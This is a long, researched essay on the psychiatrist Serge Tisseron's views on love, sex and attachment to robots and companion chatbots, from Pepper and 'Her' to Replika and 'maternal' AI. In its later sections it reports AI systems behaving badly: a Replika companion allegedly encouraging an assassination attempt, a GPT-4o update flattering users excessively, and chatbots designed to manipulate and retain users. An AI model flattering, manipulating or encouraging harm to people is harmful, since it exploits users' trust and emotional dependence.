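# Serge Tisseron on love, romance and sexuality with robots and chatbots

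## Tisseron's work and the idea of artificial empathy, to 2015

Serge Tisseron is a French psychiatrist and psychoanalyst who studies how people relate to machines that imitate feeling. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that people will love these machines even though the machines feel nothing, and that those who grow used to this one-sided affection may expect from each other what only a machine can give. He first made the argument about humanoid robots and later extended it to sex robots and chatbots that companies sell as friends or romantic partners.

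His earlier work dealt with images, everyday objects and empathy between people. According to a Université de Paris profile, he produced a thesis in the form of a comic strip in 1975, and in 1983 discovered a secret in the family of Hergé, the creator of Tintin, solely by reading the Tintin albums. He then published books on virtual worlds (2008) and empathy (2010). In *Serge Tisseron, Le Jour où mon robot m'aimera*, Papadoudi-Ros (2018) reads his book on robots as a continuation of both. Tisseron is the founding president of the Institut pour l'étude des relations homme-robots (IERHR), which studies human-robot relations. *Cyberpsychologie, le tournant*, by Tisseron and Tordo, dates the institute's creation to 2013. In IERHR's online course *Robots, éthique et société*, its researchers ask how people will regard machines that they look in the eye and talk to while knowing that the machines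 are not human.

Tisseron's *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* (2015), "The day my robot loves me", brought these lines of work together under the subtitle "Towards artificial empathy". Artificial empathy is a machine's simulation of understanding and affection. The machine detects a person's emotions and responds to them, but feels nothing. *L'empathie artificielle de la personne robot* (2019), a column by the lawyer Alain Bensoussan in *Planète Robots*, quotes the book's requirement that the robot give a person the impression that it understands them, thinks well of them and even loves them.

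### An object, an image and a person at once

Tisseron wrote in the book that American philosophers ask whether a robot will one day have real intelligence or real emotions. He asked instead why people are so quick to believe that it already has them.

Tisseron's answer, as he explained in 2015 to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, starts from three kinds of relation that people ordinarily keep apart: those with objects, with images and with other people. People use objects and throw them away. Images represent something that exists, once existed or is purely imaginary. Relations with other people involve tone of voice and facial expression. A humanoid robot mixes the three. Its owner can do whatever he likes with it, can make it look like a dream creature or a relative, living or dead, and will talk with it exactly as with a human being.

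Attachment to objects is much older than robots. According to Papadoudi-Ros, the book draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott to trace this attachment through life, from the soft toy that calms a small child to the possessions that support an adult's self-esteem. Tisseron thought that people in the West had hardly reflected on such ties, whereas Japan has recognised rituals for them. He described four roles an object can play for its owner: slave, witness to a shared history, accomplice, and partner in emotion. A partner, unlike a witness such as an old watch, has to respond, and a robot that reads faces and talks back can appear to do so.

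According to the book, people for centuries credited images with the powers of living beings, and nobody found it absurd to speak to them. In 787 the Church settled the dispute over icons by declaring that an image is only a sign, and it condemned as idolatry the belief that images have a spirit inside. The belief persisted, and Protestants were still fighting it centuries later. This gives some reason to doubt that officially reminding people that robots feel nothing would stop them from believing otherwise.

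The combination of roles in one machine is new. In the 2015 interview, Tisseron said that a robot could turn from sports coach into accountant or sexual partner in one click, and he asked how people would fit these endlessly adjustable substitutes into their lives alongside other human beings.

Some experimental evidence already pointed towards the "person" side of the analysis. In *Testing Empathy with Robots*, Tisseron, Tordo and Baddoura (2014) cite a brain-imaging study in which fourteen people watched films of someone petting or abusing either a human or a dinosaur-shaped robot. The same emotional regions of the brain responded in both cases, but more strongly when the victim was human. The sample was small, and pity for a mistreated robot is very different from love. The result fits the milder claim that people react to a robot partly as they would to a person, without quite confusing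 the two.

### Empathy and the other's freedom

The 2014 paper also sets out a model of the empathy that people may feel towards robots. It has four dimensions:

- auto-empathy, a person's empathy with his or her own states;
- direct empathy, in which a person imagines what the robot thinks or feels;
- reciprocal empathy, in which a person thinks that the robot can guess his or her own thoughts and feelings;
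- intersubjective empathy, in which a person accepts that the robot might reveal something about him or her that he or she did not know.

Each dimension has four components (action, emotion, cognition and assistance), which makes sixteen items for a questionnaire. The paper presents the model as a hypothesis to be tested in later experiments. Its purpose was partly practical, since a robot cannot help elderly or disabled people who cannot bring themselves to accept its help.

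That grid describes only the human side of the relationship. In the model's terms, a person who believes that a robot senses his sadness shows reciprocal empathy, even though Tisseron and colleagues say that a robot cannot feel emotions and can only simulate their expression. Actual reciprocity requires more than one person's belief in it, because it involves two people who each have needs, can refuse and must adapt to the other.

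In the 2015 interview, Tisseron said that empathy fundamentally means accepting the other's freedom. By this definition, a programmed machine can neither receive empathy nor give it. The machine has no freedom for its owner to accept, because the owner can switch it off or give it another character. It also can't accept the owner's freedom in any way that requires a sacrifice, because it has no wishes of its own to set aside and gives way only because a programmer made it do so. Planète Robots quotes Tisseron as calling "artificial empathy" an oxymoron for a related reason. He said that people who speak of empathy in robots mean only its emotional and cognitive forms, the recognition of feelings and of thoughts. They leave out the moral or reciprocal form, which is the capacity to put oneself emotionally in another's place.

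Others use the same term with approval. Authors writing for the Social Trends Institute, who say they introduced it, describe a research programme that aims at robots as "social partners" and at a co-evolution of humans with an artificial social species. The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Bensoussan quotes, suggest giving up the idea that emotions are private inner events and treating affect as a continuous process of coordination between individuals. On that view, it matters much less that nothing goes on inside the robot, because the emotion is in the exchange. Bensoussan himself wants the law to grant robots rights and duties close to those of natural persons.

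If Damiano and Dumouchel are right about emotion, the objection that a robot's feelings are fake is much weaker. The point about freedom holds up better, because a robot may coordinate well with a person and still have a manufacturer and an off switch.

### Pepper, the robot "with a heart"

Tisseron's standard example in 2015 was Pepper, a wheeled humanoid from the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank and its French subsidiary Aldebaran. SoftBank (2014) announced it as the first personal robot able to read emotions. The underlying technical claim was only that Pepper estimated emotions from facial expressions and tone of voice. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, went much further on stage: "For the first time in human history, we're giving a robot a heart, emotions" (Gorton, 2014, *Meet Pepper, Japan's 'emotional' robot*).

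Pepper went on sale in Japan a year later. Kageyama (2015), in *Softbank's childlike robot with 'heart' set to go on sale*, described a robot 121 centimetres tall that reacted with simulated joy, anger or irritation. When an actor praised it, it peered into his face and asked him in a childlike voice to say more. Its programmers had made it cheerful when it got attention and "depressed" when it did not, and lights in its round eyes imitated tears. Its grip was too weak for it to fetch its owner a beer. Son said that the world already had cars, planes and factory robots, and that it needed love.

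Tisseron replied that Pepper had no more heart than a washing machine. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that it simulated affection to reassure people and to get them to buy it. He was objecting to marketing that went beyond what the robot could do, and Pepper's marketing did. In his speech, Son went from describing software that sorts voices and faces into moods to speaking of a heart. In the book, Tisseron makes the same complaint about "emotional robot has empathy", the slogan of a European research project begun in 2006. He called it a lie and also a poison, because it encourages people to confuse humans with machines.

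Pepper fits most of his analysis. It could be bought, it spoke and recognised faces, and its childlike looks invited tenderness. It fits less well with his idea of a robot that can look however its owner wants, since every Pepper had the same white body. Its simulated sulking also complicates the analysis. A robot that droops when its owner ignores it seems to have needs, and so seems to offer some of the reciprocity that Tisseron found missing, although SoftBank had programmed the apparent need.

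In the same interview, he warned that companion robots could sell very well to people who live alone. Pepper did not sell that well. According to the bioethics news site Gènéthique, about 7,000 individuals and 3,000 companies had bought one by October 2016, fifteen months after the launch. Fortune (2021) reported that SoftBank had stopped production the previous August because unsold robots were piling up. The price may have contributed to the weak sales. The robot cost 198,000 yen, and buyers also paid a monthly service fee of 14,800 yen, which added up to more than the purchase price within fourteen months. The sales figures are little evidence of how attached the buyers became, but they count against the expectation that simulated emotions would be enough to sell the robot.

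### Knowing and behaving

Tisseron's worry applies even if Pepper's buyers knew it was not alive, as most of them probably did. He traces the worry to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, often described as the first chatbot, in the 1960s. ELIZA played a psychotherapist. It applied simple rules to each sentence the user typed to produce a plausible answer, often by returning the user's own words with the pronouns switched. According to Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on human-machine conversation, particularly on how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, and had not set out to invent the chatbot.

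In the opinion piece *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre*, Tisseron (2018) credited Weizenbaum with identifying a "cognitive dissonance" in people who know that a machine has no emotions but cannot help behaving as if it had them. (The psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the term in the 1950s for conflicts between beliefs, or between belief and conduct.) The most striking example in the 2014 paper is that some soldiers in war zones grow attached to their robots and are ready to risk their lives to help one. The paper treats this as a special case, since mutual aid is part of military life and a soldier may feel that the robot once saved him. Even so, this readiness is hard to reconcile with the knowledge that a robot is a machine with replaceable parts.

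The split is uncomfortable, but Tisseron thinks it also protects people. In an interview with Université de Paris, from 2016 or later, he described a "double posture" in which people have the illusion that the machine resembles them but can still unplug it like any other device. He said people would have to learn to hold these two contrary thoughts at once. "If I believe one day that my robot loves me," he said, the double posture has ended and he has entirely accepted the illusion. In October 2016 he told Le Monde, in remarks translated by Gènéthique, that the real danger begins when we believe that the robot is capable of love, because it will not love us and we will end up loving it.

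Tisseron's wording varies somewhat. In the 2018 article, the dissonance can include actually believing that the machine has emotions, whereas in the earlier interview, such belief ends the double posture. The earlier version is more useful because it identifies when the double posture ends. Someone who says good night to a robot and laughs about it still holds that posture, but someone who no longer sees anything to laugh about may not.

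Pellé-Douël (2015), in *Bonnes feuilles*, quotes the book's claim that we will have to accept both that we may love and desire robots and that they may cause great dangers.

### What the manufacturer learns

The danger that the book puts first is underestimating how much the robot's programmers and maintenance services will learn about its user, and what they might do with that information. In the passage making this point, which Le Quotidien du Médecin quoted in its 2015 review, Tisseron wrote that the danger does not come from mistaking a lopsided relationship for a mutual one.

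Affection matters here because an owner who likes the robot confides in it and forgets that it is a mass-produced machine permanently connected to its maker. The maker then holds an intimate record of the owner's weaknesses and illnesses, and can use it to make the robot more agreeable and its advice harder to refuse. Tisseron said that these super-servants would also be super-informers. He expected companies to exploit them to sell things, and thought that a political regime could use them against civil liberties.

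SoftBank's description of Pepper supports the technical part of this concern. The company advertised that the robot would connect to online databases and to an artificial intelligence in the cloud that would improve with "collective wisdom". Pepper was also meant to record moments when it sensed strong emotion in the people around it, so that a family could replay them at a wedding decades later. Son promised that SoftBank had dealt with the privacy concerns. Tisseron feared what such a system makes possible, and the case of Pepper provides no example of actual abuse. In the later interview with Université de Paris, he explained that the data would be hard to keep at home because robots of one model learn from each other through remote servers, so people never deal with a single robot, only with a community of them.

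This part of the argument does not depend on any theory of emotion. A reader who agrees with Damiano and Dumouchel that the exchange with a robot is emotionally genuine has more reason to care who else is listening.

### The limits the book proposes

Tisseron's remedies follow from the diagnosis. In the passages that Papadoudi-Ros quotes, he proposes forbidding robots a human, childlike or animal appearance, limiting the forms of attachment to them, and setting bounds to reciprocity with them. He argues that designers should give robots less personality and make them look more like tools, and that the user should always decide when the robot is on or off. The book also calls for laws to protect personal identity, including a "right to the silence of the chips", and for teaching people to live with robots. In an undated interview, also with Université de Paris, he also proposed banning advertisements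 that present robots as having emotions, and suggested transparent casings to keep the machinery visible.

Pepper would have broken most of these rules, and so would some robots that do good. The review in Le Quotidien du Médecin credits Nao, a smaller Aldebaran robot with a round face and laughing eyes, with therapeutic effects for autistic children. Tisseron approved of robots that stimulate nursing home residents and of humanoids that ask hospital patients how they are. A strict ban on humanlike and childlike looks is hard to reconcile with these uses. Later official advice has put more weight on disclosure and careful design. COMETS (2024), the ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS, acknowledged that attachment to social robots can bring benefits, warned of dependence and manipulation, and endorsed telling people that they are talking to a machine.

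In the book, Tisseron called for "humanising" robots, by which he meant robots programmed to bring people together, as opposed to humanoid ones that merely look or act human. In the interview from 2016 or later, he gave the examples of finding neighbours who share the owner's interests, remembering the birthdays of friends and relatives, and helping to choose their presents. An attentive companion robot that never talks about itself would be more gratifying than human company and could lead to what he called robot dependence. He expected manufacturers to prefer the companion because it sells more, and told buyers to refuse it. However, a humanising robot would need data about its owner's friends, tastes and family anniversaries, the kind of intimate data that Tisseron did not want the manufacturer to have.

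## Love and sex with machines, from "Her" to sex robots, 2013 to 2018

Two years before Tisseron published his book on robots, the American director Spike Jonze filmed a love affair between a man and a computer program. In "Her" (2013), Theodore Twombly is living alone after a painful separation when he installs a talking operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson, which names itself Samantha. She soon knows his mail, his moods and his habits, and they fall in love. His friend Amy admits that she too keeps company with an operating system. According to *Her*, Normandie Images' teachers' guide to the film, Samantha later feels herself becoming a mind connected to others and to the whole universe, and drifts away until Theodore loses her. He writes a farewell letter to his former wife, Catherine, and grows closer to Amy.

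Vernay (2022), in *Il giorno in cui il mio robot mi amerà*, cites the film in a review of Tisseron's book as an example of how artists and manufacturers are pushing humans and machines together. The first half of the story illustrates Tisseron's argument. Samantha is there whenever Theodore wants to talk and at first asks for nothing. Girard (2018), in *Peut-on tomber amoureux d'un robot ?*, describes her as a zealous assistant who wakes him in the morning and wishes him good night. Marion and Trichet, in *And science created… the virtual Woman*, point out that Theodore comes to desire and love the voice even though it belongs to software programmed to answer its user's demands. When Catherine hears of the affair, she tells him that he always wanted a wife without having to deal with anything real. Tisseron similarly writes in the book that people readily credit robots with feelings because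 many of them find relationships with other people difficult and disappointing.

Tisseron also foresaw manufacturers using distinct characters like Samantha's to sell robots. In the Université de Paris interview from 2016 or later, he imagined that they would give each robot a random personality when its owner first switched it on, so that one would be more patient and another more playful or bossy. Owners would then be more inclined to believe that their robot had its own identity, or even its own freedom. Theodore thinks of Samantha as his, but late in the film he learns that she is talking with thousands of other people and is in love with hundreds of them.

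The second half of the story fits Tisseron's worry less well, because Samantha develops wishes that Theodore cannot satisfy and leaves him. In Jonze's fiction the machine has feelings and can refuse, so the couple has a kind of reciprocity, and losing it sends Theodore back towards people. Companies have little reason to sell a companion that leaves its customers, and Tisseron worries about a product that imitates only the first months of this affair.

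### Dolls and sex robots

In one scene of *Her*, Samantha, who has no body, asks a young woman to lend her one, and Theodore's desire collapses when the woman looks him in the eye. Makers of sex dolls thought a body would help. According to *Dessiner l'altérité* (2020), a student thesis, the Californian company Abyss Creations presented the first sex robot, Harmony, in 2016. Harmony began as a phone app in which subscribers built an avatar and chose its measurements, clothes and personality. The company planned to put this avatar into the head of a doll with a moving face, an adjustable voice and a rudimentary intelligence.

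Tisseron had anticipated this kind of machine in 2015, when he spoke to Le Quotidien du Médecin about a robot coach that becomes a "sexual partner" in one click. The click matters more than the sex, because a human coach would have to want to become a client's lover, whereas with a robot only the owner's wishes count. The newspaper's review of the book notes that an owner could also give the robot the looks of a loved one who is out of reach. That person might never have agreed to the relationship.

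Love dolls, lifelike figures that some men buy for company as well as sex, had shown that part of the appeal doesn't depend on software. Girard quotes a 2014 article from the Japanese news site Zakzak that lists their advantages: a doll cannot betray its owner, blackmail him, run away, refuse him or become pregnant. The company Gatebox offered a talking hologram, Azuma Hikari, as a virtual wife who turns on the lights when a man comes home from work. It cost about 2,500 euros, and its advertising slogan was "Receive your wife by post".

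The anthropologist Agnès Giard, who wrote a thesis on love dolls in Japan, gives a gentler explanation. She told Girard that in Japan's animist tradition objects have souls, so a doll may well serve as a lover or a soulmate. On her account the owner may feel that he is with someone, whereas the Zakzak list recommends the doll because it involves no other person. Little was known about how either attitude affects a man's dealings with other people. Döring and Pöschl (2018), in *Sex toys, sex dolls, sex robots*, found that companies sold such products openly online, but that research on their users and effects was scarce compared with the large literature on pornography.

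The jurist Nathalie Nevejans also mentioned sex robots as a guest on Tisseron's radio programme, *Matières à penser*, in 2018. ActuIA reports that she grouped them with surgical robots, autonomous vehicles and domestic vacuum cleaners as machines that raise legal questions about their users' safety, privacy and freedom.

### The four risks of 2018

In the Swiss newspaper Le Temps in October 2018, Tisseron described four risks of machines that simulate a human relationship. He did not mention sex, but all four apply to a robot lover.

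As in 2015, he began with the company that collects what people confide to a robot. His new example was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which tens of millions of Americans received political advertising tailored to their interests and personalities. He saw the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as a defence against this danger.

Tisseron also worried that people's inner lives could become poorer without their noticing. Robots have simplified facial expressions, and people who spend time with them may simplify their own. Robots also respond to a user's past choices, which encloses the user in a bubble, much as Amazon and Google already did. In a love affair, the robot would be a partner who keeps offering whatever pleased the user last time. He feared, too, that users would come to believe that a robot can suffer and would risk their lives for it, as some soldiers were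 already willing to do.

The remaining risk was that people would prefer predictable robots to unpredictable humans. Tisseron had raised it in the book, warning that people might end up treating humans as robots, as Papadoudi-Ros notes. In 2018 he described in more detail how this might happen.

### From a gratifying machine to impatience with people

Taken together, the Université de Paris interview and the article in Le Temps give an argument in four steps:

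1. The machine is always attentive and never talks about itself.
2. It therefore gratifies its user more than a human companion can.
3. The user becomes less tolerant of human unpredictability, and may develop robot dependence, a psychological reliance on the machine.
4. At worst, the user comes to see the robot as a desirable model of a human being, and expects people to be as available, predictable and reliable as it is.

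In an invented example, Paul lives with Anne and buys a companion robot, which he talks to in the evenings. It asks about his day, remembers which colleague he dislikes, and has no troubles of its own to discuss. Anne asks about his day too, but then she wants to talk about hers. Some evenings she is too tired to listen, and some nights she does not want sex. Paul begins to find an hour with the robot more restful than an hour with Anne. After some months, her changes of mood seem unfair to him, though he used to accept them as part of living with her. Eventually he complains that she is never available and that he never knows what to expect from her. If Anne also has a robot, she may be making the same complaint about him, and both will have had little recent practice at compromising.

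The claim that the machine is always attentive is mostly conceptual. A machine without needs has no troubles of its own to talk about. A manufacturer can program apparent needs, as SoftBank did with Pepper. But the owner can switch them off, while Paul cannot switch off Anne's needs.

Whether the robot gratifies Paul more than Anne does is only partly a conceptual question. Because the robot needs nothing, Paul can have its attention without giving anything in return, but he may not enjoy it more. He may value Anne's company precisely because she could have spent the evening elsewhere. If empathy means accepting the other's freedom, as Tisseron holds, the robot cannot offer Paul what he gets from Anne on a good evening. Only observation can show how many people would choose the less demanding kind of attention anyway.

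The claim that Paul would become less tolerant is empirical, and the opposite could happen. After complaining to the robot about his colleague, he might have more patience for Anne. It would also be hard to tell cause from effect. By Tisseron's account, human relationships already disappoint many people. If the most disappointed people are the first to buy robots, robot owners will be less patient than their neighbours even if the robots have changed nothing. A researcher would have to follow the same people from before they bought a robot.

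The claim that Paul's expectations of Anne change needs the most evidence, because he could find her moods tiring and still think she has every right to them. For his expectations to change, a habit he learned with a machine has to carry over to a person. Bisconti argues in *Will Sexual Robots Modify Human Relationships?* that scholars debating sex robots had no theory of how this happens.

Cédric Enjalbert, who reviewed the book for Philosophie magazine in 2015, objected that Tisseron sometimes relied on slippery-slope reasoning and poorly supported anecdotes. The objection has some force here, because if each of the last three steps held for half of the people who reached it, only one user in eight would get to the end. Tisseron's wording allows for this, since he wrote "at worst" before describing the changed view of human beings. One in eight would still be a great many households if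 such robots became common. Enjalbert also credited Tisseron with placing the danger in people's own desire for robots, more than in the machines.

Paul has Anne, but the lawyer Alain Bensoussan, whom Girard interviewed, had in mind people who find it hard to approach others. He called artificial intelligence a real life companion that relieves their loneliness. Someone in that position would be alone without the robot, and impatience with people does harm mainly if it stops him from meeting someone later.

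### The humanising robot

Tisseron's alternative was the humanising robot, which helps its owner to find and keep human company. In the Université de Paris interview he added that the two kinds of programming can be combined. Paul's robot could listen to his complaints about work and then remind him that Anne has a job interview in the morning. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, gave Girard an example of this combination. Someone alone at home panics during a storm. The program detects the fear in her voice, tells her that the power will soon be back, suggests that she call a neighbour, and gives her the number.

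Tisseron expected the industry to prefer the pure companion, partly for its charm. A robot that cooks, plays and exercises with its owner, and reminds him to take his medicine, is also an excellent way to sell him things. Its manufacturer can profit from the hours Paul spends with it, but not from those he spends with Anne or the neighbours.

Tisseron advises buyers to refuse such robots, and so press manufacturers to design more sociable ones. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because it relies on the people least likely to refuse. If the companion is more gratifying than a person, its owners have no reason to complain. People disappointed by human relationships will be the least keen on a robot that sends them back to other people.

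In Le Temps, Tisseron set a firmer rule that robots should replace humans only in tasks that involve no dealings with other people, such as dangerous, dirty or repetitive work. Wherever there is a relationship, the robot should be a tool that helps a professional do the job better. He was writing about work, and mentioned education and health. If the rule extended to love, a therapist could use a robot with a patient, but nobody could take one as a substitute spouse. He also wanted primary schools to teach children to program robots and take them apart, which might do more to counter the illusion than a warning on the box.

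### Levy, Richardson and Bréchignac

David Levy was much more hopeful about robot spouses. In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), he predicted that by 2050 people would have intimate relationships with robots, including love, friendship, marriage and sex. According to ISRF's *When Humans Connect With Post-Humans*, Jonze's film brought this forecast to the cinema. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des machines à la frontière de l'humanité*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Nérot takes Levy's idea seriously and argues that love is not exclusively human. The article also reports that men who had had sex with robots found it pleasant, which gives some support to Levy's forecast about sex but very little to his forecast about marriage.

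Tisseron agrees with Levy that people will love and desire robots, but disagrees about what they will get in return. Marriage shows the difference, because a spouse has to consent and can leave, while a robot does neither unless programmed to.

Sherry Turkle, an American scholar who studies people's relationships with technology, attacked Levy's book for its picture of love. In passages that Roussil's *L'autre à l'ère numérique* (2024) sets for college students, she accuses Levy of praising an emotional dumbing down, a deliberate retreat from the subtleties of life as a couple, and of making inauthenticity a new romantic ideal. Tisseron shares her concern about the retreat but is more relaxed about inauthenticity, since he accepts that people enjoy the illusion as long as they can still switch it off.

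Kathleen Richardson, who campaigns against sex robots, objects to them on behalf of women. In a keynote abstract in *LSR 2017*, Richardson (2017) argues that since the time of slave-owning societies a misogynistic myth has led men to believe they can exist without women. She finds this myth in the story of Eve, whom God makes from Adam's rib, and in the men who build artificial women and imagine themselves creators of life. Zakzak's list and Gatebox's slogan support her reading, at least as evidence of how the trade and the press presented these products. Her argument explains less about Amy's attachment to her operating system in "Her", or a family's affection for Pepper. Tisseron's argument covers both, because it applies to men and women and to machines that nobody has sex with, but it does not explain why so many of the machines on sale were female.

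They differ over remedies as well. Le Quotidien du Médecin observed in 2015 that Tisseron did not go as far as demanding a ban on certain robots, as the physicist Stephen Hawking had done for killer robots. But his proposals were stricter than this suggests. If the book's rule against giving robots a human appearance were made law and applied literally, it would ban the Harmony robot and allow only its phone app.

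Catherine Bréchignac, a nanoscience specialist and in 2018 the permanent secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, was calmer than any of them. She told Girard that people can fall in love with anything that gives them pleasure, such as a painting or a piece of music, as long as they do not hope to be loved back. She added that a robot will never fall in love with anyone. Tisseron agrees about the robot, and her condition that people not hope for love in return is close to his "double posture", in which the owner enjoys the illusion while knowing that it is one.

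He is less confident than Bréchignac that people can keep to the condition. Unlike a painting, a robot with artificial empathy asks its admirer how she slept, and each reply encourages the hope that Bréchignac wants the lover to give up. Some manufacturers relied on that hope. The Japanese firm Groove X was developing a small robot to console, among others, parents whose children had just left home, and the robot's designer was convinced that people could love a robot as they love their family.

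## Talking machines and romantic chatbots, 2020 to 2026

By August 2020, when SoftBank stopped making Pepper, Tisseron had turned his attention to machines with no face or limbs. That year he published *L'emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* ("The insidious hold of talking machines"), subtitled "Never alone again". Talking machines are devices and programs that converse by voice or text, such as smart speakers and chatbots.

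In Élucid's *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux* (2026), he looked back on his reasons for writing it. Smart speakers at first did little more than play music, read the news or close the shutters, and Apple's assistant Siri could hold a simple conversation. But laboratories were preparing software that would draw on the web, summarise what it found and stir its users' emotions. Tisseron argued that a voice creates the illusion of a human presence, so people would become as attached to these machines as to humans, or more so, and come to depend on them.

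In a podcast debate with the computer scientist Laurence Devillers, Tisseron explained what changes when a machine talks. April's transcript, *Le robot, mon ami ?*, is dated July 2018, but the speakers discuss the lockdown and Tisseron's new book, which places the recording in summer 2020. Tisseron said that talking to a ticket machine merely saves typing, and that the important change comes when a machine speaks first, says good morning and asks whether you slept well, as some hospital robots already did. When we ask a passer-by for directions, we know that this person can do far more than answer, and we assume the same of a machine that talks. Owners of smart speakers try to catch them out with trick questions, discover that they are not very clever, and look forward to the next model.

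A body can even make attachment harder. Petit (2021), in *La relation empathique homme/robot*, argues that people easily form a harmonious bond with robots that do not look like them, as a child does with a soft toy, whereas a robot that looks too human may repel them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori called this effect the "uncanny valley". In *The phenomenon of attachment to ‘social’ robots* (2024), the CNRS ethics committee (COMETS) adds that physical robots suit intimate conversation less well than virtual ones because they move around in shared spaces. People also talk to each other largely through screens, and a chatbot's message arrives on the same phone as a friend's.

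Tisseron's idea of empathy was also changing. In *Cinq concepts fondamentaux de la cyberpsychologie* (2020), he predicted that machines with artificial empathy would lead us to stop regarding empathy and emotions as feelings peculiar to living beings, and to see them as links between two individuals, possibly of different kinds. This is close to the view of Damiano and Dumouchel, and far from his description of "artificial empathy" as an oxymoron. However, he was predicting how people would think, and did not claim that machines would feel anything.

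### The debate with Devillers

Devillers objected that alarming or exaggerated language made people forget how little the machines of 2020 could do. She had observed many people using them, including care home residents and people with disabilities, and had seen little confusion between machine and human. She argued that users projected feelings onto the machine because they wanted to, as a child does with a teddy bear or a man with his car, and that anyone in doubt could steer the conversation until the machine said something absurd. When Tisseron protested that he was anticipating risks and was not afraid, she answered that he wasn't the one who was afraid, but the language was frightening.

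He shared part of this complaint. In an undated interview with Université de Paris, he blamed the media and big technology companies for presenting robots as creatures with exceptional powers, which both fascinates and frightens people.

In the debate he also accepted her main observation. People judge whether something is alive partly by asking whether it has goals of its own, and machines don't fool them on this point because they know a machine has a programmer. But they also decide, more quickly and intuitively, whether to admit a creature to their circle of relationships, and they can admit a machine without thinking it is alive. In a note he later added to the transcript, Tisseron wrote that the risk is that people may feel as familiar with the machine as with those closest to them, and so fail to look critically at its manipulations.

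Devillers herself gave a good example of such manipulation. Someone asks a smart speaker for a pizza, and it orders from a restaurant that may have paid to be chosen. Customers might suspect a stranger of taking a commission, but they are less likely to suspect a voice that has kept them company for months. Both participants in the exchange had just published books on how speech can manipulate people, and they agreed more on this point than their tone suggests.

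They also argued about soldiers who grow attached to their mine-clearing robots. Devillers pointed out that these devices were remote-controlled and should not be called robots. Tisseron conceded this and described them as crates on tracks with an arm and a camera, without eyes or a voice. Some soldiers nevertheless became depressed when their machine was damaged, asked for military honours when it was destroyed, or insisted on having the same one repaired, with the same serial number. The example supports his claim that attachment does not require confusion. It also weakens his emphasis on the voice, since the machines were silent, although the danger the soldiers had faced with them may explain much of the attachment.

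Part of Devillers's reassurance has become less convincing. She said that the systems were not intelligent enough "at the moment" to take people in, but absurd answers are a much less reliable way to recognise the chatbots of 2026. Her observation that users know what they are talking to holds up better. But COMETS noted in 2024 that this knowledge does not stop people from forming a bond, so it protects them less than she hoped.

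### Replika and other companion apps

Tisseron predicted in the debate that within a few years people would talk a lot with conversational robots, especially those with a face on the phone screen. Companion apps, which companies sell as friends, confidants or romantic partners, already offered this. The Californian company Luka had launched Replika in 2017. According to COMETS, users of Replika and its competitor character.ai create an ideal friend, choose its first name, age and gender, and chat with it regularly about how they feel. The friend is always available and nearly always agrees.

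A chatbot needs little extra technology to serve as a romantic partner. A user may begin with a few personal questions, find the answers kind, and return every day until they see the chatbot as a friend and then a lover. Other apps, such as Candy.ai, offer an "AI girlfriend" from the start. The software stores what users tell it and brings it up later. If a man mentions a difficult meeting and the app asks about it the next evening, he may get the false impression that someone has been thinking of him all day.

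COMETS cites Tisseron's *Petit traité de cyberpsychologie* for the idea that people who customise a machine "bring it into the world" and become more attached to it as a result. This applies directly to companion apps in which users choose a name and a character. His recorded statements from these years concern companion machines in general. He tended not to treat every attachment to them as an illness. In their 2020 editorial, Tisseron and Tordo wrote that some behaviour then considered marginal and pathological might become a new kind of normality. They also expected that the most sought-after object might become a personality to interact with.

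Tisseron did draw a line at the point where his "double posture" ends. In a 2018 interview with Le Monde, quoted by COMETS, he described crossing it as a slip from anthropomorphism, in which people know they are projecting their feelings onto an object, to animism, in which they believe the object has those feelings. By this standard, a woman who enjoys her evenings with a virtual boyfriend is not ill, at least as long as she remembers that she is imagining his feelings.

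However, agreement can also be dangerous. COMETS mentions Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in December 2021, allegedly with encouragement from his virtual friend on Replika. His case is too extreme to tell us much about ordinary users, and the committee also thought that a bond with Replika might ease loneliness.

By 2026 people were also looking for affection in general-purpose chatbots. Euronews' *Mariages, jalousie et enfants* (2026) had a headline saying that loving ChatGPT was no longer science fiction. In *Mon ami artificiel*, Guignier (2026) cites a Harvard Business Review study in which therapy and companionship made up 11% of the recorded uses of AI in June 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. Advice on relationships and love life was also among the twenty most common uses. These figures count types of use, so they do not show how many people were in love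 with a chatbot.

### Maternal machines

Tisseron gave this kind of attachment a new name in *Machines maternelles* (2026), subtitled "When AI takes care of us". He previewed the theme that March at Ludoviales, an education event. Fourcaud (2026) reports in *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns* that he said many people look to AI for a kind of maternal substitute, and that the relationship can turn into dependence. He blamed designers as well as users. People have always attributed human traits to machines, as they did with ELIZA in the 1960s, but he said designers now add a "deceptive anthropomorphism" "to keep us hooked".

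Companies have a motive, since Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* describes user retention as a key measure of success in the industry and links it to chatbots' habit of being polite and agreeable. Its example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in early 2025, which made the chatbot flatter people excessively. Goethe-Institut attributes this to over-optimisation, so it is better evidence of carelessness than of a plan to deceive. Companies act more deliberately when they give a program a first name and a tender voice.

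In an attachment economy, companies earn money from users' emotional bond with a product. In the interview with Élucid, Tisseron says that talking machines have a different economic model from social media, which rely mainly on attention. The interviewer's introduction credits him with the view that AI is opening an attachment economy based on extreme personalisation, and that it is the most terrifying soft power ever invented. A video site can replace one clip with another as long as the viewer keeps watching, but the maker of a companion app needs its customer to want this particular companion. A subscriber who chats for only ten minutes a day is still very valuable to the company if they could not bear to cancel.

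Others use the term too, including a therapist who commented on a post by the Center for Humane Technology. The therapist wrote that the attachment economy thrives where people's relationships have already broken down, and called AI companions a "symptom and accelerant" of the problem. In answer to comparisons with teddy bears, such as the one Devillers had made, the therapist said that a child with a teddy bear still has caregivers, whereas an AI companion often takes the place of such people.

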